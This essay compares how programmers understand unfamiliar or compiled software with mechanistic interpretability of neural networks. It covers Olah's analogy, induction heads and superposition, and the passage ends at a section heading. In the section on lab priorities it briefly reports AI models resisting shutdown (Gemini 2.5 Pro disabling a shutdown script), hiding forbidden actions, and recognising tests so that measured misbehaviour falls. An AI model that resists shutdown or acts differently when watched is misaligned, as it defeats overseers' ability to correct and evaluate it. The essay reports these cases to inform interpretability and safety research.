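# What research on understanding legacy software offers neural network interpretability

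## What does it mean to treat a neural network as unfamiliar software?

Program comprehension is the study of how people understand existing software and of the tools that help them. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field in which researchers explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Its founding analogy is an engineer who has a compiled program but not its source code, and works back from it to something a person can read. Programmers have studied this problem for more than forty years and have built tools for it. How much of what they know applies to networks depends on how closely a network resembles a program.

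### Software, and what a compiler throws away

Programmers write source code, which is text in a language such as C or Java. A processor cannot execute this text directly, so a compiler first translates it into machine code, the numeric instructions for one type of processor. The resulting file is called a binary. Siegmund's 2016 review, *Program Comprehension*, gives examples of code at three levels. The first programmers had to write strings like 0000 0100 1100 1011. Assembly language, which gives each machine instruction a short word, let them write `add $t1, $t2, $t3`. A high-level language allows `t1 = t2 + t3`, but a reader still needs to know what t2 and t3 stand for to understand that line.

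Compiling a program removes much of the information that explains it. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) reports that compilers drop or only partly preserve the names of variables and functions, the comments, and much of the information about types (whether a number is a date, a price or a character). Loops and conditions turn into jumps from one address to another. A named field in a record, such as a customer's postcode, becomes a fixed distance in memory from the start of the record. Vendors commonly strip out the remaining table of function names too, so a tool that displays the code must invent labels such as FUN_0013a1f0, an example from *Behavioral Containment* (2026). Compilers also rearrange code for speed, for instance by copying the body of one function into another, so a single function in the binary may contain pieces of several that the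 programmer kept separate.

This loss doesn't harm the program, because the binary keeps everything required to run it, but the loss is permanent. A compiler may turn `price + price` and `price * 2` into the same instruction, and the binary then doesn't show which one the programmer typed. Decompilation, the translation of machine code back into a readable program, therefore aims to produce a program that behaves the same way, as Shimane and colleagues stress, and does not generally recover the original.

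Many systems still in use are legacy software, meaning that their authors, documents or source code are partly or wholly lost. Missing source code is the extreme case. In *Information Technology* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits legacy systems for Congress, identified 11 of the most critical ones in federal agencies. According to GAO, the government spends more than $100 billion a year on IT, about 80% of it on operating and maintaining existing systems. FedScoop reported that seven systems remaining from an earlier GAO list were between 23 and 59 years old. Rugaber (1995) points out in *Program Comprehension* that a program starts with a coherent design but loses it over years of repairs and extensions, so even a maintainer who has the full source may be looking at something no designer ever intended.

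Programmers seem to spend around half or more of their time understanding software. Rugaber cites a study by Fjeldstad and Hamlen that put the share at 47% of the time programmers spent enhancing software and 62% of the time they spent correcting it, though later researchers have treated those figures as anecdotal. In 2015 Minelli, Mocci and Lanza, in *I Know What You Did Last Summer*, recorded 18 developers for 197 hours and concluded that comprehension takes more time than people had assumed. Their result is usually cited as 70%, though one developer supplied more than half of the sessions. The best measurement is from 2018, when Xia, Bao and colleagues, in *Measuring Program Comprehension*, logged 3,148 working hours of 78 professionals at two Chinese companies. They found that comprehension took 58% of the time and editing code took 5%. Their software inferred comprehension from mouse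 and keyboard activity, so these figures are rough estimates. Siegmund observed that the share of time spent on comprehension had not notably fallen over thirty years of research and better tools.

Programmers study unfamiliar software in two basic ways. In static analysis, they examine the code without running it. This covers every path the program could take, including paths it may never take in practice. In dynamic analysis, they run the program on chosen inputs and see the actual values in memory, but only for those inputs.

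### A network small enough to compute by hand

A neural network is a long calculation made up mostly of multiplications and additions. Its basic unit, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The multipliers and constants are the network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The numbers that the neurons produce for a given input are the network's activations, and these change with every input.

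The standard small example is XOR, a function of two binary inputs that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No purely linear formula can compute it, as Ma (2025), in *Goodfellow Deep Learning*, explains, but two ReLU neurons suffice:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
y = h1 − 2 × h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
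| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

As the table shows, the first neuron counts the inputs that are 1. The second stays at zero unless both inputs are 1, in which case the output formula subtracts enough to cancel the count.

A network with a different pair of neurons, h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), and output y = h1 + h2 also gives the right answer on all four inputs, but it compares the inputs instead of counting them. Someone who saw only those four inputs and their outputs could not tell the two networks apart. But when both inputs are 0.5, the counting network returns 1 and the comparing network returns 0. The weights determine what a network does on untested inputs, which is much of the reason for wanting to read them.

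In practice, nobody chooses weights like these by hand, so a trained network's solution has no author in the ordinary sense. Engineers choose the architecture (how many neurons, in what arrangement), a goal, and a training procedure that adjusts the weights in many small steps until the outputs on example data are good enough.

Most language models use the transformer architecture. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it. Two kinds of component produce that output. Attention heads bring in information from other positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier position, then adds a weighted sum of transformed vectors from those positions. Ordinary neurons, like the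 ones in the XOR example, then work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

Researchers often draw all this as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the nodes as components "at some level of granularity", such as heads or single neurons. Choosing that level is difficult because researchers can't tell from the architecture which one is right.

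### Olah's table

The comparison with binaries is as old as the field's name. *Mechanistic?* (2024) traces the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers in 2020 and 2021. The first explicit definition, from 2021, compared the work to how a programmer might "reverse engineer complicated binaries into human-readable source code." On the podcast AXRP (2023), the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda called the question of how to define the term "annoyingly fuzzy" and began his answer with the same analogy.

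Olah's informal essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022) offers a short table of correspondences between software and neural networks. The first two columns below are his, and the third applies them to the counting network for XOR.

| Computer programs | Neural networks | In the XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability | Working out that it counts |
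| Program binary | Network parameters (weights) | The multipliers and constants |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Network architecture | Two ReLU neurons feeding one sum |
| Program state or memory | Layer representation or activations | The values of h1 and h2 on one input |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction | h1 as "number of ones" |

The first row names the two activities, and the others are what justify the comparison. They are not equally secure.

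Olah pairs the binary with the weights because each weight fixes how some earlier activation affects a later one, much as an instruction fixes how one memory location affects another. A weight on its own means as little as an instruction on its own. For example, the −2 in the XOR network is uninformative until one knows what h2 represents. Even its size is partly arbitrary, because multiplying everything that goes into h2 by ten and dividing what comes out by ten leaves y unchanged. The table omits a difference between weights and instructions. A program executes only some of its instructions on a given run, and a programmer learns a lot from finding out which, whereas an ordinary dense network uses every weight on every run.

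The table's strongest comparison is between a processor and a network's architecture. Engineers know the architecture exactly because they wrote it, just as a reverse engineer can usually look up what a processor does with each instruction.

Memory and activations also match well, and researchers have put most of their effort into studying activations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a resulting imbalance. Methods that break activations into parts have taught researchers a lot about what a network represents as it computes, but it is hard to connect these findings to the weights that do the computing. In the table's terms, researchers know more about the contents of memory than about the instructions.

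Olah's proposed counterpart of a variable is a feature, a property of the input that a network represents and that can be understood separately. He thinks finding features is arguably the central task, more basic even than finding modules. A reverse engineer without variable names has to work out where in memory each variable begins and ends, and then what it means. The first step is fairly easy in ordinary software. Processors operate on whole bytes, so programmers and compilers tend to keep one thing in one place. Olah sees a similar pressure in networks, where functions like ReLU act on each neuron separately, which encourages training to line features up with single neurons. But he concedes that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes this the least secure part of his analogy. A leading explanation for such neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network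 stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions.

### Why read the weights at all?

The best reason for taking the analogy seriously is Olah's further argument that nobody can understand a network by checking its output for one input at a time, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. There are about 10^236 possible images of 28 by 28 pixels, even if each pixel is only black or white. Olah argues that considering only realistic inputs doesn't solve the problem, because they also vary in a great many ways. For example, an arbitrary object could enter the frame of any photograph from any side.

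Programmers face the same explosion of possible inputs. Olah argues that they can still understand programs because code describes a program's behaviour over the whole input space without listing every case. A network's weights do this too. A network that takes those 784 pixels, passes them through two layers of 32 neurons and produces ten outputs has 26,506 weights, which determine its answer for every one of the 10^236 images. The largest language models had hundreds of billions of weights when Olah wrote, but he notes that compiled operating systems are also very large, and people have often managed to understand them eventually. He expects understanding a network to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

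The argument shows that a finite description exists, but not that a person could follow it. On that point, the comparison with operating systems relies on the unstated fact that every compiled operating system began as readable source code, which people divided into parts so that they could understand it. A reverse engineer knows that this source code existed, but nobody knows whether any comparably short and readable program would match a trained network's behaviour.

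GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, can write out the weights of a small network directly, without training. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) examined a network that Astra wrote for the arcade game Breakout. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights differed from zero. Two language models translated those weights into Python programs without running the network, and both programs chose the network's move in all 49,189 game states that the team tested. Networks produced by ordinary training look different. In one trained on a similar game, nearly every weight was non-zero. When the team trained networks on three new games of its own, Astra could tell from the weights where things were on the board but mostly missed how the game worked. The tests were different, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, the weight format does not seem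 to be the obstacle, since the Breakout network could be translated into a readable program because it had been written from a readable plan.

### A reverse engineer's opinion

In December 2022 Nanda published notes from a call with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware. The call gave only one expert's view, and Nanda said he did not know how far the parallels would hold, but it is a rare case of someone testing the analogy with a reverse engineer.

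In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda found the mindsets of the two fields "pretty analogous". Static analysis corresponds to studying a model's weights, and dynamic analysis to running the model on various inputs. Both kinds of researcher need a thorough grasp of the underlying machine. Both also look for motifs, odd patterns that appear only in particular contexts and so offer a place to start in an unfamiliar system. Nanda had expected reverse engineers to recover the whole source code, and was surprised by how little Yona wanted to decompile. Yona called full recovery a massive waste of time and described working from educated guesses towards the few parts that matter. By July 2025, when Rob Wiblin interviewed him, Nanda had also shifted away from hoping that interpretability would fully reverse engineer AI models.

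The notes describe one "big disanalogy", which concerns the variable row of Olah's table. It is very hard to find out how a network represents things, whereas the representations of inputs in software are mostly standard and easy to find. Yona's example was a program that handles images. A reverse engineer who knows how people build image software knows beforehand that the program probably has to decompress its files, and that decompression involves floating-point multiplication, which is rare elsewhere. A block of such multiplications next to the code that loads images is therefore very likely the decompressor.

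Another of Yona's examples depends even more on convention. Suppose someone wants to find the code in Photoshop that checks the serial number. A wrong number produces a pop-up window, and Windows programs create such windows by calling a system function named MessageBoxA. So the reverse engineer sets a debugger to halt the program whenever it calls MessageBoxA, enters a wrong number, and sees which call halts the program and which functions led to it. This works because the operating system has one named function for creating these windows and the programmers used it, whereas a neural network has no such function to halt at.

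In other respects a neural network is easier to study than unfamiliar software. Yona also described extracting a binary from a router without knowing the language, the operating system or even the type of processor. A researcher with a model's weights and code always starts with more than that, and can record or change any activation. The advantages differ by technique, so the analogy as a whole cannot settle much. Programmers can read instructions and watch memory whether or not a person wrote the program, but Yona's advice to get into the mindset of the programmer assumes that a person did. The question for each method is whether it works on weights or relies on facts about code written by people.

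## How do programmers understand code they did not write, and do interpretability researchers work the same way?

Programmers rarely read an unfamiliar program from start to finish. Since about 1980, researchers have asked programmers to think aloud as they read, recall code or fill in missing lines, and have built models of how understanding develops. Sulír, in *Program Comprehension: A Short Literature Review*, counted at least seven such models and suspected the number was unlimited because people and their tasks differ so much. The models disagree mainly about whether understanding starts with a guess about the whole program or with individual lines.

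### Guesses, beacons and plans

Ruven Brooks argued that programmers understand code from the top down. A programmer who knows about payrolls opens a payroll program expecting it to calculate tax somewhere. She splits this general guess into smaller ones and looks in the code for evidence. Brooks called the telltale signs "beacons". A loop that keeps swapping neighbouring items in a list is a beacon for sorting, and an experienced reader will guess "sort" without working through the loop.

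Shaft and Vessey tested part of this idea by having programmers think aloud while reading code from familiar and unfamiliar fields. According to Siegmund, programmers who knew the field stated hypotheses, while those unfamiliar with it drew inferences from the code.

In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich asked what experts know that lets them guess so well. They proposed that experts know plans, which are standard fragments such as a loop that keeps a running total, and unwritten conventions for combining them, such as that a variable's name should match its contents. In the first of two experiments, 94 beginners and 45 advanced students filled in a missing line in short programs. Each program had two working versions, one of which broke a convention. In one pair, the conventional version found the largest of several numbers and stored it in a variable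 named Max, while the other found the smallest but used the same variable name.

The advanced students did much better than the beginners on the conventional programs, but lost most of that advantage on the unconventional ones. In the second experiment, professional programmers had to recall code word for word. According to Siegmund, experienced programmers became as slow as beginners when code violated the conventions. Much of their skill was therefore knowledge of other programmers' habits. Relying on those habits can also mislead programmers. In 1991, Susan Wiedenbeck put a beacon into a program where it did not belong, and programmers misjudged what the program did.

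### Steps before purpose

Brooks's account suits readers who know roughly what to expect. Pennington (1986), in *Stimulus Structures and Mental Representations In Expert Comprehension of Computer Programs*, studied what professionals grasp first when they come to a program cold. Her example was a short COBOL program that processes a month of orders. Simplified, it runs like this:

```
set clients, orders and inactive to 0
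for each client in the file:
    add 1 to clients
    add the client's order to orders
    if the order is 0, add 1 to inactive
active = clients - inactive
print orders / active
```

A reader can extract several kinds of information from this text. Control flow is the order in which the steps run, from setting the counters to zero, through the loop, to the subtraction and the division. Data flow is what happens to a quantity such as `orders`, which starts at zero, grows in the loop and is used in the division. A reader might also ask under what conditions `inactive` increases. The program's purpose is to find the average order among clients who ordered something. No single line states this purpose, and the lines that serve it are scattered before, inside and after the loop. Pennington argued that no way of writing a program can make all these relations easy to see at once.

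She tested 80 professional programmers on short programs. Among other tasks, they judged whether particular statements had appeared in a program, and they recognised a statement faster when a related one had appeared just before it. The results suggested that they remembered the programs as a sequence of steps rather than by goals. In a second study, 40 professionals studied and then modified longer programs. They also understood the steps first, although their task seemed to influence which relations dominated their understanding later.

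The two accounts are compatible if programmers switch between methods. In the mid-1980s, Stanley Letovsky recorded professional programmers thinking aloud and described them as opportunistic. They used whatever clue came up and constantly asked why a piece of code was there, how the program reached some goal, or what a variable was. Von Mayrhauser and Vans observed developers maintaining a system of more than 40,000 lines, far larger than the programs in the earlier experiments. The developers built and moved between mental models of the software's field, the code's steps, and what those steps accomplished. In von Mayrhauser and Vans's combined model, programmers work from the top down where they can, because it is faster, and read statement by statement when they meet code that their guesses can't explain.

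Interpretability researchers can use only part of this. They know a language model's subject matter, which is text, and can often state what a model must work out to predict the next word. They know much less about how a network would do this, so they have few specific hypotheses to put under the general one.

The bottom-up route has a different problem. Pennington's programmers first understood the order in which a program's steps run. A standard dense transformer runs the same steps on every input, so a researcher who knows their order has learned the architecture but nothing about the particular model. That leaves data flow, which interpretability researchers spend much of their time tracing. They usually end up with a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that they claim produces one behaviour. Pennington's analysis offers some encouragement, because she thought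 a reader could partly recover a program's goals by tracing data flow backwards from its output. But the reader needs outside knowledge to decide which operations belong to which goal.

Letovsky's "why" questions are harder still. Software maintainers can't always answer them either, and the computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that the answers are mainly in the heads of the people who wrote the program. For a network, the nearest substitute for such an answer is an explanation of how a given part of the network reduced the training error.

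### Reading everything, or only what the task needs

Programmers also have to decide how much code to read. In *Mental Models and Software Maintenance*, Littman, Pinto and colleagues (1986) gave ten professional programmers a Fortran program of about 250 lines that kept personnel records, and asked them to add a feature. Five read systematically, tracing how the whole program worked before they changed anything. The other five read as needed, looking only at the parts they expected to change. All the systematic readers made the change correctly, and none of the others did. The researchers argued that the as-needed readers had learned what the parts were but not how they interacted when the program ran.

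The sample was only ten programmers, and they chose their own strategies, so the more careful ones may have both read more and made fewer mistakes. The program was also short enough to read in full. Sulír's review treats as-needed reading as unavoidable in larger systems, because nobody can understand the whole system.

Reverse engineers face the hardest version of this problem because they start from a binary. For *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2020), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues interviewed 16 of them and watched them retrace their work on recent projects. The engineers worked in three phases. They first got an overview, for example from the text strings in the file and the system functions it calls, then scanned the parts that looked promising, and finally ran focused experiments to answer specific questions. They mostly read code in the first two phases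 and ran it in the third. Experience mattered in every phase, but in different ways. *Decomperson* (2022) criticizes studies of human reverse engineers for being small and often depending on subjective judgement, and that criticism applies to this study too. Still, the study fits the older models, since beacons guide the engineers' search, which becomes detailed only near the end.

Itay Yona, the reverse engineer whom Nanda consulted, gave similar advice. To choose between competing guesses, he looks for inputs on which they predict different results. He put more weight on running the program early, to get a feel for it from outside, than the engineers in the interview study seem to have. In his experience, beginners waste a lot of time tracking every movement of data between memory locations. He compared them to novice chess players, who have to check whether each piece is safe, while strong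 players see this automatically. A common mistake is never outgrowing this habit, and Yona thought a mentor helps most by showing a willingness to skim, guess and move on. He also estimates how long each approach should take and switches to the next most promising one when the time is up.

This approach involves a lot of record-keeping. In interviews for *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering* (2020), experienced engineers reported trouble keeping track of their hypotheses and organising their results.

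A reader of Nanda's notes objected that experts remember learning to rise above the details but forget having to learn them first, and so would harm newcomers by telling them to skip that stage. Yona agreed, explaining that most learners he knew already understood the machine at a low level but could not yet turn that knowledge into useful research. Another reverse engineer added that people can work from the top down only because of decades of investment in tools. Programs such as IDA and Ghidra may spend hours systematically analysing a large binary, mapping its possible paths and rebuilding something closer to C, before a person starts reading the parts they need.

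Both replies suggest caution about applying Yona's advice to networks. Nanda thought interpretability was still mostly at the stage of building intuition through detailed work. To move past that stage, he suggested training a small model to do a task, working out exactly how it does it, extracting a recognisable fingerprint, and scanning large models for that fingerprint as rough evidence of the same mechanism. The field already had one good example of this approach.

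### Induction heads, a plan that nobody wrote

An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated text. Suppose a story mentions Vera Lindqvist once, and several pages later the name Vera appears again. A model with a working induction head will give "Lindqvist" a high probability as the next word, even if that name never occurred in its training data. Treating each name as a single token, the mechanism takes two steps in two different layers:

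1. A head in an earlier layer copies information from each position to the next one. The position holding "Lindqvist" now also carries the information that "Vera" came before it.
2. At the second "Vera", the induction head searches earlier positions for one that "Vera" preceded. It finds "Lindqvist" and copies it forward, which raises the probability of that word coming next.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked this out from the weights of very small models with two layers of attention heads and no ordinary neurons. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then looked for the same behaviour in more than 30 transformers, some with billions of weights. They gave a model a string of random tokens twice and checked which heads, at each token in the second copy, attended to the token that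 had followed it in the first. They used random tokens so that meaning or grammar could not produce this pattern. They found such heads in every model with at least two layers, and the heads appeared within a short period early in training.

Induction heads are about as close as interpretability has come to a plan in Soloway and Ehrlich's sense. A researcher who opens an unfamiliar language model can expect to find them, knows how they work, and can locate them with a test that takes a few minutes. Programmers share plans by convention, because they learn from each other, but separately trained networks seem to share this one without any convention, because they learn from similar text with similar architectures and copying repeated sequences is an easy way to predict text better.

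Researchers are less sure what induction heads are for in large models. Olsson and colleagues argued that they might account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to make better predictions by using earlier parts of its input. Their evidence was strong for small attention-only models, where they could remove heads and measure the effect, but mostly correlational for large ones. Some of the heads that passed the random-token test also did looser kinds of matching, such as linking a word to its translation. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) later studied 12 models in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* and found that learning a task from a few examples depended mainly on a different type of head, one that encodes which task the examples illustrate. Much like the programmers in Pennington's experiments, researchers worked out the steps well before they agreed on the purpose.

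### Beacons without a convention behind them

A beacon is useful only if it is common where the mechanism is present and rare elsewhere. Yona's clue to image decompression works because he knows how rare floating-point multiplication is in other code. Programmers learn these background rates over their careers, and shared conventions keep the rates stable from one program to the next. Interpretability researchers mostly lack this knowledge. When they find a neuron that responds to legal language, or a direction in the activations that seems to separate true statements from false ones, they often don't know how frequently something equally suggestive would turn up by chance.

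In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability methods often produce plausible but false explanations. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the pictures, because it tested a very large number of spots without correcting for the number of tests, and some passed by chance. Méloux and colleagues collect similar results from interpretability, where several popular methods, including some that intervene on the network to test cause and effect, can produce plausible explanations for networks whose weights are still random. These networks have learned nothing, so no explanation of what they learned can be correct.

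These are false beacons like the one Wiedenbeck planted, but they arose unintentionally. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty and test it against explicit alternatives. One obvious comparison is with an untrained copy of the network. Induction heads hold up well in this comparison because Olsson and colleagues followed models through training and saw that the heads were absent at first. Researchers have not tested many of the field's other signs this way.

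### Two laboratories change their priorities

Even with trustworthy beacons, researchers would have to choose between reading a whole network and reading only the parts they need to answer a question. Two of the largest interpretability teams have now moved towards the second option.

Google DeepMind's team announced its change of approach on 1 December 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). The team wrote that near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach and that the field's useful results had come from very incomplete understanding. It now starts with a problem that matters for safety and chooses a "proxy task", an objective test on current models that should show whether the team is making progress on that problem.

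Much of the team's reasoning came from disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, which they had spent much of 2024 working on. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that people can interpret each direction. The team had judged these tools largely by how closely the rewritten activations matched the originals, but later found that a closer match was little evidence that anyone understood the model better. They learned more from testing the tools on specific tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on these directions would cope better with unfamiliar data, and this turned out to be mostly false. They concluded that sparse autoencoders help when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for, but that when there is a clear target, collecting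 data about it works better.

One of their own investigations involved little interpretability in the usual sense. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a test in which it solved maths problems and would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that its instructions conflicted, since it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. They rewrote the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, and the model then complied every time. Much like Yona, they made a guess and tested it with an input that would separate it from the alternative, and they didn't look inside the model because the question didn't require it. The team also limits open-ended exploration and aims to find out within two weeks whether a direction is working, much as Yona sets a time for each line of attack.

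Anthropic's team followed a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's former main aim as fully understanding the mechanisms of networks by breaking them into interpretable components. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic science. One reason is that Anthropic has had to investigate serious misbehaviour by its models, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on knowing what was happening inside the model at the time.

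Another of Lindsey's reasons is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out the intermediate steps, so reading their written reasoning may reveal less than it used to. Google DeepMind's team recommends trying the simplest method first, which in the Gemini case was reading the reasoning, but Anthropic's team expects to need tools that read activations because that method may stop working.

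Its natural language autoencoders are an example. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes represented that it was being tested without mentioning it in its output. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the team checked its findings with other methods. In Brooks's terms, the descriptions are hypotheses that researchers still have to confirm.

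Both teams are therefore reading as needed, for much the same reason as programmers who maintain very large systems. Littman and colleagues described the risk that someone who studies only the parts relevant to a known problem may miss an interaction with a part that seemed irrelevant. In safety work, the most dangerous behaviour may be one that nobody has thought to ask about. A targeted method can succeed without removing this risk. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team found a direction in its activations associated with being tested and subtracted it, and the rate rose to about 8%. The result was valuable, but the researchers already suspected that the model could recognise tests and knew what to look for.

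One critic of the Google DeepMind announcement raised a broader objection, that researchers can almost never predict how the most important discoveries will prove useful. The critic asked what would have become of Newton or Darwin if they had kept only to plans that should pay off within ten years. Nanda, Engels and colleagues conceded that this might be right. They disagree among themselves about how much undirected research the field needs, and they want some of it to continue, but they argue that too many researchers already prefer it.

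The strongest recent evidence for continuing the complete programme comes from the company Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up on reading networks directly because they misread their early examples. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Using better tools on a newer model, Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job when their positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job.

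He also describes a pattern in how neurons develop that could serve as a beacon. A neuron starts by detecting one thing and then adds others related to it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy" as well, and later "do it yourself", where those letters aren't next to each other. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think the things it detects are unrelated.

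*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly and predictable. According to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%. The post's author regrets that outsiders cannot check whether this holds for the leading laboratories' unpublished architectures, but expects at least some of it to.

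If these findings hold up, systematic reading becomes much more realistic, particularly since Cammarata expects AI agents to run the experiments in bulk. People have had to read large programs selectively because their time is limited, and many agents working at once would relax that limit. But a description of every neuron would still mostly describe parts. The five programmers who failed in 1986 also had that kind of knowledge, but they did not understand how the parts worked together.

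## Does a network have anything like variables?

A description of every neuron is useful only if neurons are the right units to describe. Reverse engineers have the same problem with a program's memory, which is one long row of numbered bytes. They have to find out which bytes belong to a variable before they can work out what the variable means.

### How a reverse engineer divides memory

Suppose a function in a binary receives the address of an unknown record and does three things with it:

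```
load 4 bytes from address + 0, compare them with 18 as a signed integer
load 8 bytes from address + 8, pass them to strlen
load 1 byte from address + 16, keep only its third bit
```

The size of each load shows how wide the variable is, and the way the code uses the value shows its type. The first four bytes hold a whole number. The code passes the eight bytes at position 8 to strlen, a standard C function that counts the characters in a piece of text, so they must be the text's address. The byte at position 16 contains at least one yes-or-no flag. No instruction uses bytes 4 to 7, which are probably padding, since processors handle an eight-byte value best when its address is divisible by eight and compilers leave gaps to arrange this. A reverse engineer might guess that the record describes a person, with an age, a name and some settings.

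Decompilers automate much of this work. They collect every access to memory, group the accesses by position and size, and carry a type from one variable to the next whenever the program copies a value. A single call to a well-known function can therefore determine the types of many variables.

The hardware makes this easier. Processors address whole bytes and have separate instructions for integers and floating-point numbers. A variable also tends to stay in one place, either at a fixed address or at a fixed distance from the start of a function's working memory. The main complication is that compilers reuse space, so the same location may hold a loop counter and later a price. Reverse engineers tell the two apart by following each value to the instructions that use it.

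### Which directions are the units?

A layer's activations are also a long row of numbers, and researchers can record all of them, but most of these clues are missing. Every activation is the same kind of number, and the network multiplies and adds them all, so researchers can't infer widths or types from the operations. A feature could also be a pattern across many numbers instead of a single one, such as 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second. Geometrically, such a pattern is a direction. Researchers writing in Anthropic's online Transformer Circuits Thread use the term "linear representation hypothesis" for the idea that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions.

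The network's design does not single out particular directions in the residual stream. An engineer could apply the same rotation to every vector in the stream, adjust the weights of the attached components to match, and get essentially the same outputs. The design therefore gives no more reason to treat the seventh number in the vector as a variable than to treat some mixture of the seventh and eighth as one.

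Neurons are different because functions like ReLU act on each number separately. ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). But rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating it back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes the result, so the computation depends on the directions of the individual neurons. Researchers call such a set of directions a privileged basis. Olah likens the resulting pressure towards single neurons to the way processors work on whole bytes.

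In special cases, researchers can avoid the question. Olah notes that in transformers with only attention heads, researchers can describe every operation in terms of the model's inputs and outputs, much as one can describe a simple function by its arguments and result. Researchers first found induction heads in models of this kind. Most networks also have ordinary neurons, so the question remains for them.

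### Three features in two numbers

Superposition is easiest to see in a small case. Suppose a network has to store three features in two numbers. It can give them three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

feature 1: (1, 0)
feature 2: (−0.5, 0.87)
feature 3: (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores several features at once by adding their directions. It reads a feature by multiplying each stored number by the corresponding number in that feature's direction, adding up the products, and applying ReLU.

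| Active features | Stored numbers | Readings of 1, 2 and 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 only | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only feature 2 is active, the reading of feature 1 is −0.5, and ReLU removes the error. When features 1 and 2 are both active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1. When all three are active, they cancel out, and the stored numbers are the same as when none are active.

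This can still be worthwhile if features are rare. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only about 0.03% of inputs. The network can then represent a third feature while making only occasional mistakes.

Programmers also pack several things into a small space. A single byte can hold eight yes-or-no flags, and a program reads one of them with a mask, which sets all the other bits to zero. Applying the mask 00000100 to the byte 00000101 gives 00000100, which shows that the flag is on. The other seven flags don't affect the result, because each flag has its own bit. Packed flags make it harder to see where one variable ends, but a reverse engineer who has found the masks can recover every flag exactly, whereas superposition can lose information permanently.

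The Bloom filter is a closer match in software. It records a set by switching on a few bits for each item. Different items can share bits, so the filter sometimes shows an item as present when nobody added it. Programmers accept these errors because the filter saves so much space, but they also know the rule that assigns the bits.

The trade-off improves with more dimensions, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows very quickly. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B has a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, and about 459,000 neurons add their outputs to it. At most 4,096 directions in that space can be exactly at right angles to one another, so most of these outputs must overlap at least slightly.

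### Learning the directions from recordings

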